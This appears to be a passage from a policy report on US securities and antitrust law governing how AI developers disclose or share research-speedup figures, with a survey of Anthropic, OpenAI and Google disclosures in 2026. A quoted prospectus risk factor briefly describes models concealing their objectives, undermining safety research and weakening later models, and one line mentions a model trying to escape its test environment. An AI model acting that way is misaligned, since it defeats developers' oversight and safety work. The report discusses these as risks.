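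A wide confidence interval would not make a developer's estimate immaterial. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that reports of cold remedy users losing their sense of smell could be material, even though there were too few reports to be statistically significant.

The exact speedup may matter less to investors than the general fact that AI is speeding up research. They would probably value a developer with a speedup of 1.97 almost the same as one with 2.03, unless crossing 2 had consequences under the developer's own safety policy, such as delaying a model. Once METR had published an estimate of about 2 for Anthropic, a similar internal figure would have added less to the total mix of information available to investors.

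### Silence and half-truths

Investors cannot always sue when a company breaks one of the SEC's reporting rules. *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) concerned a company that stored oil, including a high-sulphur fuel that an international shipping rule was about to restrict. The company later announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. Investors argued that the company should have reported the shipping rule as a known trend.

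The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. They must show that the omission made something the company said misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out a required item.

The ruling makes complete silence safer than a partial answer. The table applies the ruling to a developer whose private estimate is just under 2, assuming the estimate is material and the developer isn't selling shares.

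| What the developer says publicly | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the speed of its research | Investors would have no claim under this part of the rule, but the SEC could act if the speedup was a known trend |
| "AI has made our research slightly faster" | Misleading |
| "AI has made our research faster, but not yet by a factor of 2" | Literally true, but possibly misleading if the developer also thinks the figure may exceed 2 |
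| "Our research may accelerate in future" | Possibly misleading, because it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility |
| "Our best estimate is just under 2, and it could plausibly be higher" | Safe if the developer believes it and has a reasonable basis |

Alphabet, Google's parent, faced the problem in the fourth row. After it discovered a flaw that exposed the data of users of its Google+ social network, it told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed the investors' lawsuit to proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar case against Facebook in 2024 but dismissed it without ruling on the legal question.

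Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must also show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Either would be difficult to prove if the developer's researchers disagreed about the speedup. An internal document with a central estimate would make the proof easier, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to discourage staff from writing one.

An old statement can become misleading as research speeds up. A company must correct a statement that was wrong when made, but courts disagree about whether it must also update one that was right at the time. A developer that truthfully reported an acceleration of 1.5 in January might therefore have no clear duty to announce in June that the figure had reached 2, unless it repeated the old figure or was selling shares.

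### Opinions and forecasts

An estimate of progress acceleration is partly an opinion, because it depends on which benchmarks and earlier period the developer chooses. In *Omnicare*, a pharmacy company had told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. Leaving out facts about the basis for an opinion can still make it misleading, but a company need not disclose every fact that points the other way.

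A developer could therefore say it believes its speedup is below 2 without listing every analysis that gave a higher number. That statement would be harder to defend if most of its analyses gave higher numbers, or if it had never analysed its speedup.

A 1995 law gives forecasts extra protection. Investors can't successfully sue a listed company over a forecast that it identified as one and accompanied with meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, they have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The law could protect a statement like "We expect our next model to double our pace", but not "Our pace has doubled", because that describes the present.

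This safe harbour does not apply to initial public offerings. Courts may still find that specific warnings kept a forecast from being misleading, but a developer selling shares for the first time can be less sure of winning a lawsuit over its forecasts. It therefore has a reason to leave ambitious forecasts out of its prospectus and publish them after it lists.

### Stricter rules for a share offering

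A company that sells shares to the public has to file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contained a material error or left out a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error or omission. *Macquarie* does not protect a company here, because section 11 expressly covers such omissions.

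Anthropic's offer price was $83 a share, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion. If the price fell to $63 because investors learned of a serious omission, and everyone who had bought in the offering recovered the $20 difference, Anthropic would owe almost $20 billion. Damages cover only the part of a fall below the offer price, so someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened could not recover the first $28.50. Anthropic could also reduce the damages by proving that something else had caused part of the fall.

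Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated properly. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which handled Anthropic's offering, therefore had reason to ask for the evidence behind any speedup claim in the prospectus. Such requests are a form of private verification, although bankers and their lawyers are not well placed to judge a benchmark analysis. The SEC reviews prospectuses but doesn't vouch for them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus.

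A share offering can also limit what a company discloses voluntarily. The 1933 Act prohibits offers to the public before a company files its registration statement, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that raises interest in the shares. When Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement, it used a rule that permits only basic facts about a planned offering. A few days later, it published *When AI builds itself*, which included internal data on its research speed. Its lawyers presumably thought this would count as research communication rather than advertising for the shares. The SEC allows companies in this position to release ordinary factual information more freely than predictions.

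### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, 2026, 15 days before it began presenting the offering to investors, which is the shortest gap the SEC's staff normally allow. The company then amended the statement several times.

| Date | What Anthropic or METR disclosed |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the speedup from AI below 2 |
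| October 26 | Anthropic's prospectus describes its models as increasingly performing its research |
| November 2 | Anthropic adds that it may soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| November 5 | METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expects from future models |
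| November 19 | Trading begins |

In the October version, Anthropic presented research automation partly as a danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its statement that its models "write a large and growing share of our code". Anthropic warned that if those models misbehaved, they could undermine its research, including safety research, or introduce weaknesses into later models. It added that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended might decline as the models got better at concealing their objectives.

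Anthropic also warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks, alongside a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models. A developer that expects faster research to bring costly regulation has to tell investors about that risk, and officials can read the prospectus too, so it is harder for the developer to hide an acceleration from governments.

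IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, translates at length the passage that Anthropic added on November 2. Anthropic wrote that it had previously been slow to notice a large acceleration and might be again. It said it could soon meet its threshold, based on internal measurements and expectations for its next models. It had determined that no existing model met the threshold, but was still assessing the data.

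The admission about the past is consistent with the Google+ case, because a company that has already missed one acceleration shouldn't describe missing one as only a possibility. The caveat that the analysis is unfinished also helps under *Omnicare*, because investors know from it that the conclusion about existing models might change. The passage gives no figure for the acceleration, but an investor who knew that the threshold was 2 could infer that Anthropic thought the acceleration was close to it.

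Anthropic may have added the passage because METR, an outside evaluator, was about to publish. If the prospectus had included nothing specific about an acceleration that METR then reported, buyers could have argued that the prospectus was incomplete. Alternatively, the SEC's staff may have asked for the change, or Anthropic's view may have shifted as it analysed more data.

IT之家 notes the sceptical reading that a prospectus is also a sales document. A warning that research is accelerating dangerously can attract investors who want a stake in the fastest developer, so a company can use its risk warnings to share favourable news while still urging caution. But section 11 also applies to risk warnings, so Anthropic would have taken a considerable legal risk if it had invented the acceleration to raise its share price.

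On its website for the offering, Anthropic listed a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency among its quarterly highlights. A company can achieve such a gain by serving customers more cheaply, so investors would need to know how Anthropic defined it before treating it as evidence of faster research.

### Telling some investors but not others

Private companies can show selected investors their speedup estimates in confidence, but listed companies have much less freedom to do so. Under Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, a listed company that intentionally gives material information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it must publish the information at the same time. If the company discloses it unintentionally, it must publish promptly, generally within a day.

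Suppose an executive told a fund manager over lunch that the latest internal estimate was close to 2. If the estimate was material and not already public, the company would have to announce it. The executive could instead ask the manager to agree to confidentiality first, but the manager could not then trade until the information became public or out of date. Most investors would accept this only briefly, for example while negotiating a large purchase of shares.

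The regulation does not stop a developer from giving its estimate to a government agency or, in most cases, an outside evaluator. Anthropic can therefore keep showing METR its internal data. Publishing through an evaluator also reduces a developer's legal exposure. *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) held that the maker of a statement under Rule 10b-5 is the person with ultimate authority over its content and publication. METR controlled its conclusions, so a court would probably treat the November estimate as METR's statement, even though Anthropic could redact evidence. If Anthropic repeated the estimate in its own reports, it would be responsible for that statement.

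### What can remain a trade secret

Securities law has no general exemption for trade secrets. A company can't leave a required and material fact out of its prospectus just because a rival would find it useful. Even in its contracts, it can redact only details that are immaterial and that it normally keeps confidential.

A developer can keep most of its methods secret, because none of the rules requires it to disclose them. It can tell investors that its research has accelerated and might accelerate further without describing the workflows that rivals would most like to copy.

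The protection weakens once the developer explains the speedup. Suppose it credits AI with doubling its pace, but internally attributes most of the increase to extra computing power. It would have to disclose that cause too or withdraw the explanation, because investors would otherwise expect the speedup to continue even if the company stopped buying chips. The disclosure could be general and need not include how the company divides its computing power.

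A listed developer has less freedom to keep a bottleneck secret if it threatens the business. The developer would be misleading investors if it told them it expected further acceleration while its researchers believed that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop that acceleration within months. It would need to disclose the shortage but not the technical details.

### Why the same speedup may not matter at Alphabet

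Materiality depends on the size of the whole company. In the earlier example, the expected gain was 5% of the value of a company that only builds AI models. If models account for a tenth of a larger company's value, the same gain is only 0.5% of the total. The SEC's staff have warned companies not to treat 5% of a financial figure as a strict cut-off, but a reasonable investor is less likely to care about the smaller gain.

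Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft earn most of their money from products such as advertising, cloud computing and software, so their lawyers could reasonably conclude that the companies need not report an internal research speedup of about 2x. Silence from these companies is therefore weaker evidence that their research is slow. Outsiders wouldn't learn much from Alphabet's accounts either, because it has reported the cost of developing general AI models among its corporate costs, not as a separate business.

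The argument has limits, because a research speedup may affect far more than the value of the models themselves. AI could threaten Alphabet's search business or greatly increase demand for Microsoft's cloud services. These companies also cite AI to justify enormous investments. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its AI infrastructure. Investors asked to fund this expansion would have a stronger claim to know how quickly the research was advancing. A large company that chooses to discuss its speedup must still avoid misleading investors if the subject is material.

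SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is another mixed case because it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. It listed in June 2026, five months before Anthropic. Axios was then discussing OpenAI as another possible listing. If OpenAI offers shares to the public, it will face the same strict liability as Anthropic did, and it will find it harder than Alphabet to argue that its research speed is immaterial. It could begin by submitting a confidential draft, so the public might not know at first that it had applied.

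### Proposals for AI reporting rules

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report AI's material effects on their operations and products. SEC chairman Paul Atkins preferred to rely on the existing rules, which leave companies to judge what is material. Strauss and colleagues want more specific rules.

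The committee's categories, like the European code, would not necessarily produce a speedup figure. A more specific rule might require companies to report progress acceleration, the earlier period used for comparison and the share of it they attribute to AI. If the rule applied regardless of materiality, it would also cover Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Companies' reports would be easier to compare, and a company that switched to a more flattering measure would have to explain why.

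After *Macquarie*, however, investors who bought shares in ordinary trading could not sue a company under Rule 10b-5 merely for leaving the figure out. The SEC would have to enforce the disclosure rule itself. Private developers would not have to file the report unless the SEC extended the rule to them, so it would also give companies a small reason to delay listing.

The SEC's job is to protect investors, not to monitor AI risk. Broader disclosure requirements can be vulnerable, as happened with the climate reporting rules that the SEC adopted in 2024, was immediately sued over, and stopped defending in 2025. The SEC could more easily justify requiring a speedup figure as financial information, from a developer whose whole business depends on its research, than as a warning to the public.

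Shareholders can also ask a company to publish more. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company controlled by Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so a shareholder proposal to report research speedups could not pass without the founders' support.

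## Antitrust limits on sharing speedup figures between rivals

When a publicly traded developer discloses speedup figures to its investors, its competitors can see them too. Antitrust law generally allows this, but it may prohibit two developers from giving each other the same figures in private. It is even stricter about agreements to act on the figures, such as a pact to slow down once the figures pass some level.

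### When exchanging information breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Competitors can violate it by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), companies that made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the Southeast told each other, on request, what they had last charged or quoted particular customers. The Supreme Court found that this had weakened price competition.

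The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Gypsum* (1978) that exchanges of information between rivals are not automatically illegal, because they can make a market work better. Courts usually judge them under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court set out what makes an exchange of information between rivals suspicious. Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies, which employed most of their industry's workforce, had allegedly used a consultant to compile detailed salary data and then held down pay. The court allowed the lawsuit to proceed. It considered current data more dangerous than old data, and figures for identifiable companies more dangerous than broad averages. Some of the oil companies' averages covered as few as three firms. Publishing data makes it less dangerous, because workers or customers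 can use it to find a better deal, but the companies had not shown theirs to their staff. Exchanges are also more dangerous in concentrated industries, because a few large companies can coordinate more easily than many small ones.

Most of these factors give frontier developers reason to be careful. There are only a handful of them, and a developer's current speedup helps rivals estimate when its next model will arrive. However, a speedup is not a price or a salary, so a plaintiff would have to show how exchanging the figures weakened competition, for instance by leading both developers to invest less.

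Companies used to have clearer guidance. In the 1990s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge healthcare price or pay surveys that met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, any data shared with competitors had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to cover at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. Lawyers in other industries relied on the same test, but both agencies withdrew it in 2023.

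In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, they considered the guidelines outdated because of later court rulings and advances in computing. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. The agencies began an inquiry into replacement guidance in February 2026, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, lists information exchange among the subjects they could address. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old tests still suggest which exchanges are less risky, but they no longer offer any assurance.

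The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors use similar factors but are stricter in some ways. They treat certain exchanges as restrictions "by object", so the Commission does not have to prove any effect on the market. These include exchanges about pricing intentions, production capacity and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. A developer that told a rival its speedup and what this meant for its next model could fall into the last group. One private disclosure can be enough, because the Commission presumes a company that accepts such information will use it.

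Publication reduces the antitrust risk in Europe but doesn't always remove it. In 2016 fourteen container shipping lines agreed to change how they announced price increases, after the European Commission objected that their public announcements might help them coordinate.

### Why rivals might want to share

Richard Clarke's *Collusion and the Incentives for Information Sharing* (1983) studies firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Clarke concluded that if competitors gain from sharing information only when they collude, sharing is evidence of collusion.

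Suppose two developers sell access to similar models, and each decides how much capacity to offer. Providing capacity costs them nothing. The price is *a* minus their combined capacity, where *a* reflects demand and is equally likely to be 90 or 150. Only the first developer knows which. If it keeps this secret, the second offers 40 either way, while the first offers 25 when demand is low and 55 when it is high. If it shares what it knows, each offers 30 when demand is low and 50 when it is high.

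| What the first developer does | Its average profit |
|---|---|
| Keeps the information secret and competes | 1,825 |
| Shares the information and competes | 1,700 |
| Shares the information, then colludes and splits the profit | 1,913 |

Sharing hurts the first developer because its rival then expands when demand is high, which is when capacity is most valuable. The first developer would share only if the two were going to collude.

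Xavier Vives (1984), in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium*, and Esther Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, showed that the answer depends on what the firm knows and how it competes. For firms that sell similar products, the results are:

| What the firm knows | If firms choose quantities | If firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| How strong demand is for everyone | Keep it secret | Share it |
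| How low its own costs are | Share it | Keep it secret |

A firm that competes by choosing how much to produce wants rivals to know that its costs are low, because they will then produce less. Developers that order chips long in advance are probably closer to this case, so they may gain by sharing news of a speedup that only they can achieve. Because a firm may gain from sharing without colluding, sharing alone does not prove collusion. But the models behind this argument assume that firms decide whether to share before they know their figures, so they fit a standing arrangement to share better than a single announcement.

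Information can also help rivals keep to an agreement. Suppose two developers each earn 10 a month at an agreed slow pace. If one secretly speeds up, it earns 15 a month until the other notices, and then both race and earn 6 each. A developer that looks a year ahead and expects to go unnoticed for *d* months gains 5*d* by cheating and later loses 4 × (12 − *d*). Cheating is profitable if *d* is more than about 5.3 months, so a verified figure every quarter would prevent it. The same reasoning led Fudenberg and Koh to favour revealing internal progress, and it applies equally whether the developers want to avoid a catastrophe or to keep charging customers for an old model.

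Companies may use public disclosure to coordinate with rivals. In *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* (2020), Thomas Bourveau, Guoman She and Alminas Žaldokas studied American firms after other countries made cartels harder to run by offering leniency to members that confessed. Firms exposed to the change began publishing more detail about their customers, contracts and products, and later became more profitable. Firms usually hide such details from rivals, so volunteering them suggests some wanted rivals to know. But Bourveau and colleagues did not observe coordination directly, and the firms may have had other reasons to inform investors.

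### Four ways to share a speedup

| Arrangement | Who sees the figures | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes its own past speedup | Everyone | Low |
| A third party publishes an old average | Everyone, but without individual figures | Low to moderate, depending on how many developers take part |
| Two developers exchange current figures | Only the two developers | High |
| Developers agree to slow down when figures pass a level | The developers and perhaps an evaluator | Very high |

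A developer that publishes last quarter's speedup acts alone, and customers and investors, as well as rivals, can use the figure. The antitrust risk rises if the developer also makes an offer to its rivals. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with analysts to describe the terms on which it would compete less aggressively on price with its only rival. A developer that announced a speedup of 2 and promised to slow down if OpenAI did too would be making a similar offer, although for a different purpose.

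Developers could also agree to publish the same measure on the same dates, so that none gave its rivals information without getting the same in return. This would still be an agreement to exchange information, but the antitrust risk would be fairly low if it covered only past results and anyone could read them.

With so few frontier developers, an average does little to conceal each company's figure. A survey of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI would fail the old antitrust test for healthcare surveys, which required at least five contributors. Waiting three months to share the figures might not be enough either, since a lead in research can last longer than that.

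Using a third party doesn't make an exchange lawful, as the example of the oil companies and their consultant shows. If METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, privately passed one company's unpublished speedup figure to the other, it could become the channel for an unlawful exchange. Publishing its estimates avoids this problem.

A private exchange of speedup figures between two developers would have most of the features that worried the court in *Todd*, because the figures would be current, specific and hidden from customers. Developers could reduce the risk by discussing how to measure speedups but not exchanging their results. They could also share safety information that reveals little about their progress, such as how a model tried to escape its test environment.

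An agreement to slow down is the most dangerous of the four because it directly limits competition. Car makers have twice faced cases for allegedly agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American companies of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

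Those agreements made cars dirtier, whereas slowing AI development might make it safer. But American courts give safety arguments little weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has suggested.

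On September 18, six days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, four subscribers to AI services filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to do so. They argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

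Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They cite his statement that some safety conversations would need a government waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case, because publicly supporting a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to carry one out. Even so, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep speedup figures out of any discussion of pace.

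Developers have two safer ways to slow down. Each can adopt its own threshold, as Anthropic has, provided it doesn't negotiate the threshold with rivals. They can also lobby together for a law that slows everyone, because American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government even if the resulting law would reduce competition.

### Proposals for an exemption

Developers have complained for years that antitrust law discourages them from working together on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what the law permits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has given an example. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which one company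 trains a model on the outputs of another company's model, and had not discussed how to counter it.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites this testimony in arguing for an exemption. Its writers, who helped develop the proposal, acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Removing the legal risk therefore might not lead developers to share much more.

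One proposed precedent comes from cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Their statement did not protect companies from private lawsuits, so Congress added an antitrust exemption in 2015.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced in July, would do something similar for AI. It covers AI that improves other AI, but only if this creates a substantial risk of another listed harm, such as helping to build weapons, disrupting critical infrastructure or weakening human control. Two developers could share speedup figures if they could prove they did so in good faith and almost entirely to reduce that risk. A developer that also used its rival's figure to plan its own chip orders could lose the protection. The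 bill also doesn't protect exchanges of price or cost information, which might include compute spending, even though developers would need some compute data to interpret each other's speedups.

The bill would also let companies agree, for the same purpose, to delay developing or releasing AI. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand but would not need its approval. The department could go to court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

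After Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in September, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to create one through the annual defence bill.

Opponents fear that an exemption would shelter collusion. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulation together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation could keep new competitors out, and the exemption could let existing ones stop competing. Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out supporting an exemption for similar reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

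The bill's safeguards partly address this objection, since companies would have to prove their purpose and could still be sued for conduct outside it. But the Justice Department would have to keep notices of planned slowdowns secret from the public. Customers might never learn that developers had agreed to delay a better model, so they would have little chance to challenge a false safety claim. Publishing the notices after a few months would make such challenges easier.

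Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Guidance is easier to revise than a statute, and companies can already ask the agencies to review a specific plan. But a review often takes months, and neither guidance nor a favourable review would stop a private lawsuit like the one over the alleged slowdown.

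An antitrust exemption for exchanging information is easier to defend than one for agreeing to slow down, because rivals that only share warnings about dangerous models can keep competing. But an information exemption could reduce what the public learns about research speedups. Developers that want to know how fast their rivals are moving currently have a reason to support common public reporting, and they would need it less if they could lawfully exchange the figures in private.

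## What the leading developers have disclosed, compared with the predictions

By December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each published several measures of how AI affects their research, although no law required it. Google had published fewer. Most other leading developers had given only general figures about coding or had said little about research.

| Developer | What it disclosed | Where and when | Who checked it | What it left out |
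|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of AI agents, experiments run and success on research tasks | Company reports, September and November 2026 | OpenAI only | How much of the rise in success came from easier tasks |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of labour uplift, rising from about 1.5 to 4 | Company reports, 2025 and 2026 | METR criticised a related survey | Any direct measurement of output without AI |
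| Anthropic | Share of research led by AI, and division of compute | Website, September 2026 | Outside evaluators, in future | How much faster the work went |
| Anthropic | Progress acceleration of about 2 | METR's assessment, November 2026 | METR | Most of the strongest evidence |
| Anthropic | Upper limit on most models' training compute | Article, December 2026 | Anthropic only | Exact compute for each model |
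| Google | Share of code written by AI; finding of no significant overall speedup | Alphabet figure, early 2026; safety report, October 2026 | Google only | Time saved by AI-written code |
| Meta | 30% rise in output per engineer | Call with investors, January 2026 | Meta only | Figures for AI research alone |
| Microsoft | 20 to 30% of code in some projects written by AI | Conference remark, April 2025 | Microsoft only | Figures for AI research alone |
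| xAI | Safety tests of a model | Model card, September 2025 | xAI only | Research speedup |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Model weights and technical papers | With their models | Anyone can test the weights | Any prominent measure of research speedup |

### OpenAI's two reports

In its first report, on September 6, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

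The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it can have, so outsiders would struggle to prove the claim wrong. OpenAI also reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Interns need supervision too, but someone who read only the announcement might have expected the agents to need less.

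OpenAI had more data on how much AI its researchers used than on what they gained from it. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by August they ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked.

Researchers were also delegating more kinds of work to agents, such as monitoring training runs, though high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. Fewer people came to the sessions where some teams helped colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding these sessions. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly.

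OpenAI gave no figure for labour uplift or progress acceleration in September. It concluded only that AI was "meaningfully accelerating" research, and warned that progress would probably not speed up as much as the individual measures.

It did publish unusual data on the effects of restricting its own research. In August it tightened security around its new Astra models, and over the following week the computing power allocated to them in one type of training fell by 59%. About 85% of the computing power Astra lost went to other models. A regulator could infer that restricting one model may do little to slow a company's research overall.

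OpenAI published its second report on November 18, with separate sections on inputs, process and outputs. Without anyone stepping in, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

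The main caveat is that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated. Agents are much better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If agents' success rates stayed at 80% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 5% to 43% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46%. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, and the models had probably improved as well. Learning what to delegate also makes researchers more productive, but that is different from progress in the models themselves.

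Spending rose even faster than success. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, four times as much as in mid-August. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are higher than its own cost of running the models.

In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would also hypothetically have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Assuming the alternative was to work without agents, six people with agents were worth about as much as ten without. That implies a labour uplift of a little under 1.7, because making people faster is worth more than adding the same proportion of staff. Under Cotra's formula, an uplift of 1.7 would speed up overall progress by only 15 to 20% if compute stayed on its old trend.

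This is far below the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March. But Anthropic asked about output instead of headcount, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, even hypothetically. The two surveys therefore can't show which company has gained more.

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's data should make readers less confident in METR's conclusions about Anthropic. OpenAI researchers' use of AI rose about tenfold after July and their lines of code rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so one might expect a similar acceleration at both companies. The near-plateau in experiments could mean that computing power had become the constraint, or that researchers were running better experiments rather than more. OpenAI also reports its scores on a capability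 index, which are a closer measure of how much progress has accelerated than a count of experiments.

The people OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop". They said humans came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas.

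### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's 2025 technical report on Claude Opus 4 included a staff survey. That August, its engineers and researchers estimated that AI had raised their productivity by about 50%. Heavy users of a later model reported a median uplift of 2x, and in March 2026 research staff reported a median of 4x. Anthropic asked different groups about different models each time, so the figures are not directly comparable.

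Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and weights each task by how long it would take a person. Claude supplied some of the ratings used for this figure. OpenAI likewise used an AI agent to judge whether its agents had succeeded, so an error common to AI judges could affect both companies' results.

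METR's heavily redacted assessment followed in November.

In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed Anthropic's trend in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers rarely share this information. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published OpenAI's trend the month before and suggested that developers individually adopt limits based on it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described his release as responding in kind.

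He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 computing operations, and that algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the total includes all stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that, because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones may have used more.

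Outsiders can use these statements. If algorithms account for 80% of normal progress instead of half, Cotra's formula with equal weights needs a labour uplift of about 5, rather than 9, to double progress. California's and New York's laws use the same compute limit, and backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring computing power would miss models trained with so little compute. Anthropic still hasn't disclosed how much compute it used for each model, which a rival would need to know to work out how efficient Anthropic's latest methods are.

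### Google and the other developers

Google's two main disclosures give very different impressions. AI generated half of the company's new code by early 2026, according to an Alphabet figure that Chan and colleagues cite. But *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved.

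AI can write a large share of Google's code without speeding up its AI research by as much, because much of that code has nothing to do with AI research and writing code is only part of research. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was helping to write about 30% of the company's code, but put the resulting gain in engineering speed at only 10%. An investor who heard only the first figure could easily have overestimated the speedup.

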